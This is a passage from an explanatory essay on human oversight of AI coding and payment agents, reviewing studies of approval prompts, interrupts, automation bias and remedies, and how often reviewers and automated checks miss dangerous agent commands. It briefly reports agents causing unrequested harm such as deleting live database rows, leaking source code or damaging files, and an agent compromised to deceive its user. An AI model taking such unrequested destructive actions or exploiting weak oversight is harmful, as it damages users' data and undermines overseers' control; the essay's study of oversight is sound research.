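The best data on how people use such controls come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, people with about ten sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns (stretches of work in response to a user), while experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users also relied more on automatic approval, which lets Claude act without asking each time. Its use rose from 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750 or more.

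The two trends are consistent if experienced users stop approving each action and watch the agent instead. They then have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad command, which they could simply have refused when they were approving every one.

But experienced users could produce the same figures without watching more closely. Anthropic also found that people interrupt more on complex tasks, and experienced users may hand over harder work. Suppose something worth stopping happens in 10% of new users' turns and 18% of experienced users' turns. If both groups notice half of these problems, they will interrupt in 5% and 9% of turns, and the experienced users will also miss more problems.

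The most experienced users are also an unusual group. Anthropic's figures on automatic approval cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared had averaged about five a day. People who tried Claude Code and stopped using it are missing from this group, so the difference between new and experienced users may not mean that individuals changed their habits.

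The published reasons for interrupting are mixed too. In a table reproduced by The Decoder, a technology news site, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much in another 17%. Some users had enough help to continue on their own. A correction may well come from someone following the work closely, but people can also remember a missing fact when they aren't watching, and a hung program is easy to notice. To show that experienced users monitor better, researchers would need to count the problems those users let pass.

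Even an attentive user may have little time to act. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so someone who needed 68 seconds to notice, decide and send a stop command would be too late for more than half of all turns. The longest turns give users more time to intervene, but more can also go wrong during them. By early January 2026, one turn in a thousand ran for over 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes in late September.

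Claude Code also pauses on its own, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. In 35% of these pauses it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request. When it asks before an action, the user can redirect it before that action happens. Users still need a stop button, because a model can be confidently wrong and carry on without asking.

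### When other people have already acted

How much an operator can undo depends partly on how the agent did the work. Chen and colleagues observe that two sets of actions can look equally capable but differ in how easily people can inspect or reverse the results. If the invoice agent pays through the bank's programming interface, it can leave a list of reference numbers that someone can use to cancel the payments. If it clicks through the bank's website, it may leave only screenshots.

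Even a complete list does not help reverse what other people have done since. Suppose the agent pays $4,000 for an order that the company had cancelled. The supplier sees the payment, loads the goods and hires a haulier. If the company then takes the money back, the supplier still has a lorry on the road and a bill to pay. The company could accept the goods, or return them and cover the freight, but either would require a new agreement with the supplier.

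Undoing changes can also do damage inside the company. If someone restores the payment records from a copy made at 9 a.m., everything colleagues entered since then disappears. Invoices the agent paid after nine also look unpaid, so the agent may pay them again when it restarts. Correcting the wrong entries one at a time is slower but leaves other people's work alone. Even these corrections won't reach a colleague who has already used the day's total to decide how much cash to move, because the payment records don't show that anyone relied on that total.

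An action is easiest to undo before anyone else knows about it. The company can cancel the Northfield payment until 4 p.m., but the agent notifies the supplier as soon as it sends the money. If the agent held its notices until 4 p.m., suppliers would have less reason to act on payments that the company could still cancel.

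## How often do reviewers miss errors, and why?

An approval prompt or a stop button is useful only if someone notices that an action is wrong. The share of errors that people noticed in recent experiments ranged from under 10% to over 80%.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published one of the larger experiments in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

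Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused their command. Claude Code's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). It blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused.

Those counts also show that a person would have added little to the software. The check let 116 commands through, and testers caught six of them (5%), compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. If the software's and testers' mistakes had been unrelated, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands the software missed seem to have been harder for people too.

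Testers also got worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who saw it late may have differed from the others in ways besides tiredness.

With more than a thousand testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two points either way, but the study's design raises other doubts. Anthropic sells the product that won the comparison. The testers also had no project of their own at stake, and developers whose files were in danger might have looked harder. On the other hand, people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and real dangers are often less obvious than these commands. The rate for working developers could therefore be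 higher or lower.

More basically, Anthropic gives no false rejection rate for this experiment. A tester who refused every command would have scored 100%. In March the company reported that the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, but that figure comes from different material, and there is no equivalent figure for the testers.

Outside readers have been more cautious about the check than about the finding on human reviewers. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed that people stop paying attention to repeated requests, but noted that the check would still have let 11% of the commands through. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test using deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a miss rate well above the 17% Anthropic had reported, particularly because the check did not examine some file edits.

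### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, some with manual approval and some in auto mode. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0 for severity, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Harm of 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

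Flagged sessions are not a random sample, though, and that alone could produce such a gap. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, of which six were harmful. If the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged automatic ones would be harmful, even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't publish the figures needed to rule this out.

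Users also chose their own mode, and many had written rules that let some commands run without asking, even in "manual" sessions. Some of the harm in those sessions may have come from commands that nobody reviewed. The experiment with paid testers is much better evidence about what people do when a request is on the screen.

### When the mistake carries an AI label

Neither comparison shows whether people trust a mistake more because an AI made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* by showing 1,339 teachers in Greece the same mistake and changing only its supposed author.

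Each teacher saw one student's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. In one version four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposal was too harsh. In the other only one was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposal was too generous. The researchers told a random selection of teachers that a colleague had proposed the mark, and told the rest that an AI system had. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

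When the proposal was too harsh, teachers' final marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.58 points if they thought it came from an AI, a difference of 14%. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds and counties, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22%, which is the figure the researchers emphasise. When the proposal was too generous, its supposed source made no reliable difference, but that estimate is imprecise and doesn't rule out an effect of the same size.

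The AI label accounts for a fairly small part of the problem. Teachers who believed they were correcting a colleague still left almost half of the error in place, even though the proposed mark was three points off and the list revealed the answer. People seem to rely on a number that is already on the page, regardless of who proposed it.

It is less clear why the label matters only for harsh marks. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." In the researchers' analysis, perceived ability explains most of the effect. But teachers rated the AI as less able than a human marker in both versions, though the gap was smaller when it was harsh, and they gave these ratings after choosing a mark. The effect appeared mainly among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, though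 the differences between some of these groups are uncertain.

If the pattern carries over to payments, a clerk might readily correct an agent's overpayment to a supplier but let an underpayment stand. The experiment can't show whether this gets worse over a working day, since each teacher marked only one exercise and no real student's grade depended on it.

### Errors that need knowledge to find

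In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with a task closer to checking invoices. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in companies' greenhouse gas reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Each person saw ten tables, and the last seven counted towards the results. Four of those seven came with a wrong figure.

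People caught 82% of errors with a wrong digit and 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of errors that required understanding the rules about which emissions count. Lack of knowledge also led people to reject correct figures. Only 21% accepted one correct figure that required knowing about two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity.

The same people with the same attitude to AI were therefore good at finding one kind of error and bad at finding another. For the invoice agent, a payment of $8,400 against an invoice for $4,800 resembles the easy kind. A payment that matches its invoice but breaks the supplier's contract resembles the hard kind, and a clerk who doesn't know the contract will probably miss it however long they look.

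A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference to accuracy, perhaps because it was only £0.75. Whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong also made no clear difference, so early mistakes did not make people more wary.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered questions about AI at least a week earlier, sceptics were more accurate overall but also rejected more correct figures. Making reviewers more sceptical might not help, because sceptics may differ in other ways. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so they can't say how many errors people would have made on their own.

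### When supervision helps

Watching an agent can protect people from mistakes they would have made themselves. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built websites that manipulate visitors for their study *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, for example with a pre-ticked consent box or an extra item slipped into the cart. Each of their 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, on eight others. They supervised by watching recordings, which they could pause, and could skip ahead to reject what the agent was doing.

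Supervisors avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone on 10 of the 16 designs, equally often on 4, and less often on 2. The researchers report 14 improvements because they count the ties. Averaged over all 16 designs, the avoidance rate was 85% with supervision and 72% without. For the consent box, the rates were 80% and 33%.

Some of the improvement came from Operator itself. In an earlier test without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those five, supervisors avoided the manipulation 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people alone. An agent that stops at the right place can apparently draw attention to a manipulation that a person would otherwise miss, though the supervisors still got nearly half of these cases wrong.

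Each rate comes from only about 11 people, so one person can shift it by about nine percentage points. Participants often avoided a manipulation by abandoning the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. This counted as a success, but the study included no harmless websites, so it can't show how often nervous supervisors would abandon a task that was going well.

People were also slightly less likely to report noticing anything manipulative when they supervised the agent, and several looked only at what it had chosen. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." This is harmless when the agent chooses well, but it makes a bad choice harder to notice.

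### Automation bias, fatigue and shortcuts

Researchers first studied automation bias in aviation. In a 1998 flight-simulator study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues distinguished two kinds of error. Pilots could miss a problem because the automation failed to report it, or follow a wrong instruction from the automation when other instruments contradicted it. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

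The clearest way to isolate automation bias is to have some people do the same task without the machine. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three experiments in which people sorted images by whether they had more dark or more light cells, some with an AI's advice and some without. The AI gave wrong advice about one type of image. People who saw the advice made more errors on those images than people who didn't, so the advice had misled them. The task was easy, since the people who saw the advice made almost no errors on the other images.

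But people also miss many errors when no AI is involved. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), scientists reviewing manuscripts in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the planted errors or weaknesses, and training helped little. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites almost the same range for doctors checking patient messages drafted by AI. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but reviewers would still miss many errors even if they never trusted AI too much.

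Detection rates can be even lower when the agent is working against its user. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed that someone had compromised their agent and was using it to deceive them. In some of the nine scenarios, experts in the field were more easily fooled.

Approval fatigue comes instead from the number of requests, and would occur even if the person thought poorly of the agent. The best sign of it is that the share of dangerous commands Anthropic's testers caught fell from 17% to 5%. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands that came early, before they had much reason to be tired.

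Many people who tire of approval prompts stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files, and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, some of which were also among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effects, so reading it carefully would have helped little.

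People who review code carefully can also be inattentive to approval prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. Heavy users may hear about more incidents, but the result gives little support to the idea that warning people is enough. The answers are self-reported by volunteers, and the researchers discarded most of the 583 submissions as duplicates, too hasty or otherwise unreliable.

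Reviewers also miss errors because they take shortcuts, which can look like careful work. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had too much code to read in full, so they checked things that were easier to read. Many reviewed the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed summaries for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent when the subject was unfamiliar. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, shipped a feature written in it after reviewing every line and deciding that they "looked legit."

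The researchers regard these habits as necessary because there is more work than anyone could check in full. Each habit works only while the substitute gives the same result as a full check. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed, but agents can make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a test in which nine AI judges made so many of the same errors that their verdicts were worth only about two independent votes.

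### Why rare errors are easy to miss

A reviewer who is rested, reads everything and doesn't trust the agent too much can still miss most errors if errors are rare. Signal detection theory explains why. Psychologists developed it in the 1950s from work on radar, where operators had to decide whether a faint blip was an aircraft or noise. The theory separates two factors that determine a detection rate: how well someone can tell wrong items from right ones, and how suspicious an item must look before they reject it.

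Suppose each payment gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. For correct payments, these impressions form a bell curve around 0. For wrong payments, they form a bell curve around a higher number, s. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so they overlap, and some correct payments look worse than some wrong ones. The distance s is the reviewer's sensitivity. The reviewer rejects every payment that looks more suspicious than a certain cut-off, and the cut-off with the lowest average cost is

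cut-off = s / 2 + ln(k) / s, where k = (1 − p) · R / (p · L)

As before, p is the share of payments that are wrong, R is the cost of a false rejection and L is the loss from a miss.

Suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity of 2 and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If half the payments are wrong, k is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the best cut-off is 1. The average wrong payment is one standard deviation above that cut-off, so the reviewer catches 84% of wrong payments. If 1% are wrong, k is 99, its logarithm is about 4.6 and the best cut-off rises to 3.3. That is 1.3 standard deviations above the average wrong payment, so the reviewer catches only about 10% of them.

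| Share of payments that are wrong | Best cut-off | Wrong payments caught | Correct payments rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer's ability is the same in every row, but the number of correct payments they could reject by mistake changes. In 1,000 payments with ten errors, a reviewer who kept the cut-off at 1 would catch eight of the errors but also reject 157 correct payments. With the cut-off at 3.3, the reviewer makes 9.5 mistakes on average, nearly all of them misses. Someone who approved everything without looking would make ten, so reviewing is almost pointless if both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

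Visual-search experiments have found this effect in people. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools among other objects, much as airport staff search luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images had one and 30% when 1% did. Later work from the same laboratory attributed most of the effect to a change in the cut-off rather than a loss of sensitivity. People move the cut-off less than they should under the formula if both mistakes are equally bad, perhaps because they consider a miss worse.

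Many experiments on AI oversight include a far higher share of errors than reviewers meet at work. For example, in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 proposed actions each, half of them unsafe. In one unsafe case, the user had told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent proposed to send a file built from the raw invoice rows. With a plain prompt, reviewers caught 45% of the unsafe actions and rejected 8% of the safe ones. With the full evidence, organised around the action's consequences, those figures rose to 76% and 14%.

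Because this study reports both rates, it is possible to work out the reviewers' sensitivity:

s = z(detection rate) − z(false rejection rate)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations. The result is about 1.3 with the plain prompt and 1.8 with the full evidence. The extra evidence therefore helped people tell safe actions from unsafe ones, and it also made them readier to reject. But if only 1% of the actions had been unsafe, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.8 who weighed both mistakes equally would do best to catch about 4% of them. A company that expected to catch 76% in daily use would be badly disappointed.

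The rarity of harmful commands may also explain some of the apparent fatigue in Anthropic's experiment. After fifty harmless prompts, people are tired, but they have also learned to expect harmless prompts. The fall from 17% to 5% could mean that testers stopped reading and lost sensitivity, or that they kept reading but became harder to alarm, which raised their cut-off. To distinguish these explanations, Anthropic would need to know how often testers refused harmless commands early and late in the session.

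### What this means for the remedy

A reviewer can have a low detection rate without being incompetent, and a replacement with the same ability and incentives, reviewing the same stream of payments, would probably do no better. The company can instead change the cut-off, the share of errors among the cases people see, or how clearly errors stand out.

The cut-off depends on how bad each mistake is for the person who makes the decision. The invoice company's reviewers catch half of the wrong payments and hold 2% of the correct ones, which gives them a sensitivity of about 2. The formula implies that they behave as if a wrong payment were 12 times as bad as a wrongly held one. In money, it is 200 times as bad, because a wrong payment costs $4,000 and a wrongly held one costs $20. The difference would make sense if an angry supplier phones the clerk who held a payment, but nobody traces a missed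 error back to the person who approved it.

With the cut-off that suits the company's costs, the same reviewers would catch about 91% of the wrong payments and hold about a quarter of the correct ones. The combined daily cost of both kinds of mistake would drop from about $10,200 to $4,200. However, they would also hold more than 120 correct payments a day, and each would probably cost more than $20 once suppliers began to complain or leave. The company may prefer a cut-off somewhere in between, but it should choose one deliberately instead of letting it depend on what clerks find least annoying.

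Small inconveniences can also move the cut-off. Beck and colleagues required some of their workers to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. Those workers rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, and their overall accuracy was about the same, at 68% compared with 66%. The same shift would be expensive for the invoice company, where a miss costs 200 times as much as a false rejection. Requiring reviewers to fill in a reason for every rejection could cost the company far more than the minute of staff time it takes.

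An automated check can raise the share of errors among the cases a reviewer sees by passing on mainly suspicious ones. If two in three of the payments that reach the reviewer are wrong, as in the invoice example, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 who treats missing a wrong payment and rejecting a correct one as equally bad should catch about 91% of the wrong payments. The reviewer still won't see the errors that the check lets through.

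Better evidence raises reviewers' sensitivity, which improves detection most when errors are rare. If missing an error is as bad as flagging a correct payment, raising sensitivity from 2 to 3 increases an optimal reviewer's detection rate from 84% to 93% when half the payments are wrong, and from 10% to 49% when 1% are. An experiment with many errors could therefore make a better screen seem only slightly helpful, even though it would catch about five times as many errors in the company's real work.

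## What helps reviewers catch more errors?

A remedy that slows review down has to catch enough extra errors to justify the time. In the payments example, each percentage point added to the detection rate saves an average of 40 cents per payment, and a minute of a reviewer's time costs $1. An extra minute is therefore worthwhile if it raises the detection rate by more than 2.5 points, say from 50% to 53%, as long as false rejections don't rise much. That is a small increase, but for several popular remedies there is little evidence of any increase at all.

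### Making people think first

Some designs, called cognitive forcing functions, try to stop people from accepting an AI's answer by reflex. The term comes from medicine, where checklists and compulsory pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 online workers.

The workers looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI advised them, and for a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient. In the plain versions, its suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation. In the forcing versions, workers had to answer before they saw the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. Another version had no AI.

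| | No AI | Plain suggestion | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced thinking more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI's advice was bad, but people did much better on the same meals with no AI. Forced thinking also made no real difference to the overall score. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with a plain suggestion and 67% with forced thinking. Forced thinking may have led them to ignore some good advice, though the gap is small enough to be chance.

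The invoice company would benefit from that trade. Catching 19 percentage points more of the wrong payments would save $7.60 per payment, while wrongly holding five points more of the correct ones would cost about $1. But the company shouldn't count on a gain that large, because its reviewers see one error in a hundred and these workers saw one in four.

The three forcing designs gave similar results, so it isn't clear that recording one's own answer works better than waiting. Workers found these designs more complex than the plain ones, and those who liked and trusted the AI most tended to do worst when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues also report that people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more. They did improve more at giving the full answer (the ingredient and its replacement), but people who enjoy hard thinking less improved by a similar amount at picking the ingredient.

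Later studies are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on psychiatric judgements of violence risk. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither.

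According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. People who answered them accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who got the what-if questions, but not reliably fewer than people who got no questions. After the researchers adjusted for participants' traits and the tasks, the odds of a correct judgement with the assumption questions were less than half the odds with no questions. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, although the people who got them accepted the most faulty drafts.

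Recording a judgement first doesn't make people immune to bad advice either. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far pathologists moved from their own estimates towards an AI's, using

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

On average, experts moved 51% of the way from their own estimate to the AI's. An expert who first estimated that 20% of the cells in a sample were cancerous, and then saw an AI's estimate of 40%, would typically settle on about 30%. Experts moved further toward the AI's estimate under time pressure.

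Reviewers can find it hard to give up a mistaken first judgement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record an estimate, their evidence and their confidence before the software reveals the AI's answer, but leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance on the AI or reinforces accountants' initial mistakes.

For a payment, the reviewer could enter the amount and account number before seeing the agent's draft. Software could then compare the entries with the draft, so nobody would have to notice a discrepancy. But the reviewer would have to take the account number from the company's own records, because copying it from a forged invoice would reproduce the agent's error.

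Doing this 500 times a day would also be tedious. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a forcing design can raise average performance in an experiment while teaching experienced reviewers to type meaningless text. It recommends adding extra steps only where people rely on the AI too much. The company could require the extra entry only for payments to new or changed accounts.

### Why explanations often fail

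The evidence in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) suggests that explanations, which are supposed to let people see where an AI's reasoning went wrong, often make people more comfortable with the AI without making their decisions more accurate. The review covers 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants in total, about a third of them from healthcare.

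One reason is that people can treat an explanation as a sign of competence and never examine its content. Another is that it steers their attention. In a study of 92 radiologists, heatmaps marking suspicious areas on mammograms improved accuracy when the AI was right but led to overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the marked areas and neglected the rest.

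Changing the amount of detail in an AI's explanations doesn't reliably help reviewers catch more errors. Complex explanations added to people's mental workload in a study of hiring decisions. In a study of 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, very simple explanations were especially misleading when the AI was wrong. Offering several kinds of explanation didn't help people detect wrong recommendations either.

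In five studies where 731 people had to solve mazes with an AI's help, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations did reduce overreliance when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the maze. This may explain many of the failures, since a busy person has no reason to verify an explanation if doing so takes as much work as the original task.

Romeo and Conti describe these studies without pooling their results, and the tasks vary too much to say whether explanations help in general. Still, designers can use the maze result to judge an explanation by how easily a reviewer can check it. A reviewer can't check "The agent is 97% confident that this invoice is valid", but can confirm "the price is $2 above the one in clause 4" in a few seconds if the explanation links to the clause.

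### Warnings about AI error

Warning reviewers that the AI can be wrong takes almost no effort. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments using the task from *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, in which people sort images by whether they contain more dark or more light cells. The AI was always wrong about one type of image, which made up 10 of the 60.

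In the first experiment, each of 175 students read either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives participants' error rates on the images where the AI was wrong.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
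| Warned about errors | 13% | 17% | 32% |
| Not warned | 29% | 30% | 35% |
| No AI | – | – | 4% |

Students who read "80% correct" made errors on 20% of these images. The group that read "20% wrong" had received the same information, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically reliable.

The second and third experiments used the same warning and nearly the same procedure, but the warning's benefit fell from 13 points in the second to three in the third. Even with the warning, people in the third experiment made eight times as many errors on these images as people who worked without AI. On the equally difficult mirror-image samples, where the AI gave correct advice, people made errors on 3% to 5% with its help and 13% without it.

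Warned participants also seemed to do better after the researchers switched the AI off. They repeated its error on 15% of the relevant images, compared with 24% for people without the warning and 6% for people who had never had AI help. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the bias people had picked up, but the difference between 15% and 24% was not reliable, so the result is only suggestive.

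Most participants already knew that the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, over 80% of those with AI help said they had noticed errors, and on average they put the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. But they didn't know which recommendations to doubt, and a general warning doesn't help with that. The company would probably do better with a specific warning, such as "this account number has never received a payment", than with "the agent can make mistakes".

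### Training and rewards

Experience helps reviewers resist wrong suggestions but doesn't fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found much less automation bias among the more senior trainees in a simulation, but the sample was very small, with only 20 trainee radiologists.

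Neither study tested a training course, and experience takes years to acquire. Romeo and Conti's review includes an experiment with 40 university students that comes closer to testing training. Students who received background knowledge about lending relied less on an AI's wrong predictions about loans. The invoice company could similarly give its clerks a one-page summary of each major supplier's contract, which would help them catch errors they miss because they don't know the rules.

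Teaching people about AI may be less straightforward. In a study of 9,000 people identifying aircraft, those who knew a moderate amount about AI relied on it too much, while those who knew the most were best at judging when to rely on it. The study didn't randomly assign people to different levels of AI knowledge, so it doesn't show that a short course would do harm. But it is a reason to test reviewers after a course instead of assuming it worked.

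There is little evidence that rewards help reviewers catch more errors, although in theory they should. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) explains that people check an AI's advice when checking is easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. But the small bonus that Beck and colleagues offered made no clear difference. In another experiment, reviewed by Romeo and Conti, 93 people chose job candidates with an AI's help. Telling them about possible errors made them check more, but emphasising their responsibility did not.

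A badly designed reward could also make things worse. If a clerk earned $100 for each error caught and lost nothing for holding a correct payment, the easiest way to earn the reward would be to hold every payment. The company could deduct 50 cents for each correct payment held, to reflect that missing an error costs it 200 times as much as holding a correct payment.

### Breaks, rotation and a second model

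Mitchell and colleagues propose compulsory breaks, moving people between tasks, and dividing long or high-stakes supervision into shifts. These ideas are plausible, but the paper reports no experiment on people supervising agents. In the payments example, a ten-minute break after every 50 minutes of review would add five paid hours a day, or 60 cents per payment. The breaks would pay for themselves if they raised the detection rate by 1.5 percentage points.

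It might not, because a break can relieve tiredness but can't make reviewers expect more errors.

A second AI model could point reviewers to the doubtful cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists second opinions among the methods that have improved people's reliance on AI in experiments, but gives no figures. Suppose an AI agent prepares 500 payments in a day and gets five wrong. A second model drafts its own version of each payment and disagrees with the agent on three of the wrong ones and, mistakenly, on ten of the correct ones. A reviewer who starts with those 13 will find that almost one in four is wrong.

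Two of the 487 payments on which the models agree are still wrong. At the usual detection rate of 50%, reviewing all 487 saves about $8 per payment and costs $3.40. But the review would no longer be worthwhile if the label "both models agree" made reviewers so relaxed that they caught less than about 21% of the errors. As with two human approvers, a second model adds little if both models rely on the same forged invoice.

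### Does supervising agents erode the skill it needs?

All these remedies assume that the reviewer knows enough to recognise an error. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's point about fading skills to AI agents and argue that reviewers will lose this knowledge. They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", because someone who supervises an agent spends less time looking for evidence and considering alternatives.

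They add that training could make the problem worse. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on their approvals will produce more output like that, which is even harder to review properly.

Researchers have found evidence for parts of this argument. Vicente and Matute's participants kept repeating the AI's error after the AI was removed. Vicente and Matute also cite a case study in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to an AI's predictions. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

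The central claim is still an inference. The classification experiments lasted about 15 minutes, and adopting an AI's error is different from losing a skill. The essay writers were using AI to do a task, not supervising an agent. The training loop is a hypothesis. Dhanorkar and colleagues observe that most work on AI oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. A direct test would measure clerks' error detection rates before and after six months of supervising the agent, and compare them with the rates of colleagues who still processed invoices by hand over the same period.

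One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that search engines return results for users to evaluate, while agents take actions that users must authorise, often as part of a long plan. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first point is convincing, but neither point shows that the loss is permanent. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, unwarned participants' errors fell from 35% to 24% as soon as the AI was off, so at least part of its influence disappeared quickly.

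The evidence on screens suggests that better tools help reviewers but aren't enough on their own. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, giving reviewers better evidence greatly improved detection. But better evidence can't do much for someone who has no time to read it. Mitchell and colleagues propose some tools themselves, such as grouping related actions for review. They also argue that reviewers need critical thinking to use explanations, which long use of AI may weaken, and that no screen can make up for an exhausting shift or a reviewer's poor understanding of the work.

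Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people maintain their skills by regularly doing the underlying task without AI. If processing an invoice by hand takes ten minutes, doing five a day would cost the company $50 a day per clerk. That would be a small price for protecting against skill loss, if the loss is real, and the clerks could also keep paying suppliers when the agent is down.

### A job in which people can say no

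A reviewer also needs permission to act on what they find. Mitchell and colleagues want companies to reward careful oversight, drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and keep reviews away from people who benefit when the AI's output is approved. For the invoice company, this means letting clerks hold any payment without a manager's consent and not ranking them by payments released per hour. Suppliers' complaints about a delay should go to someone other than the clerk who held the payment.

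Time and boredom matter too. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of specialists in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases, but some also chose tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is a poor way to find errors.

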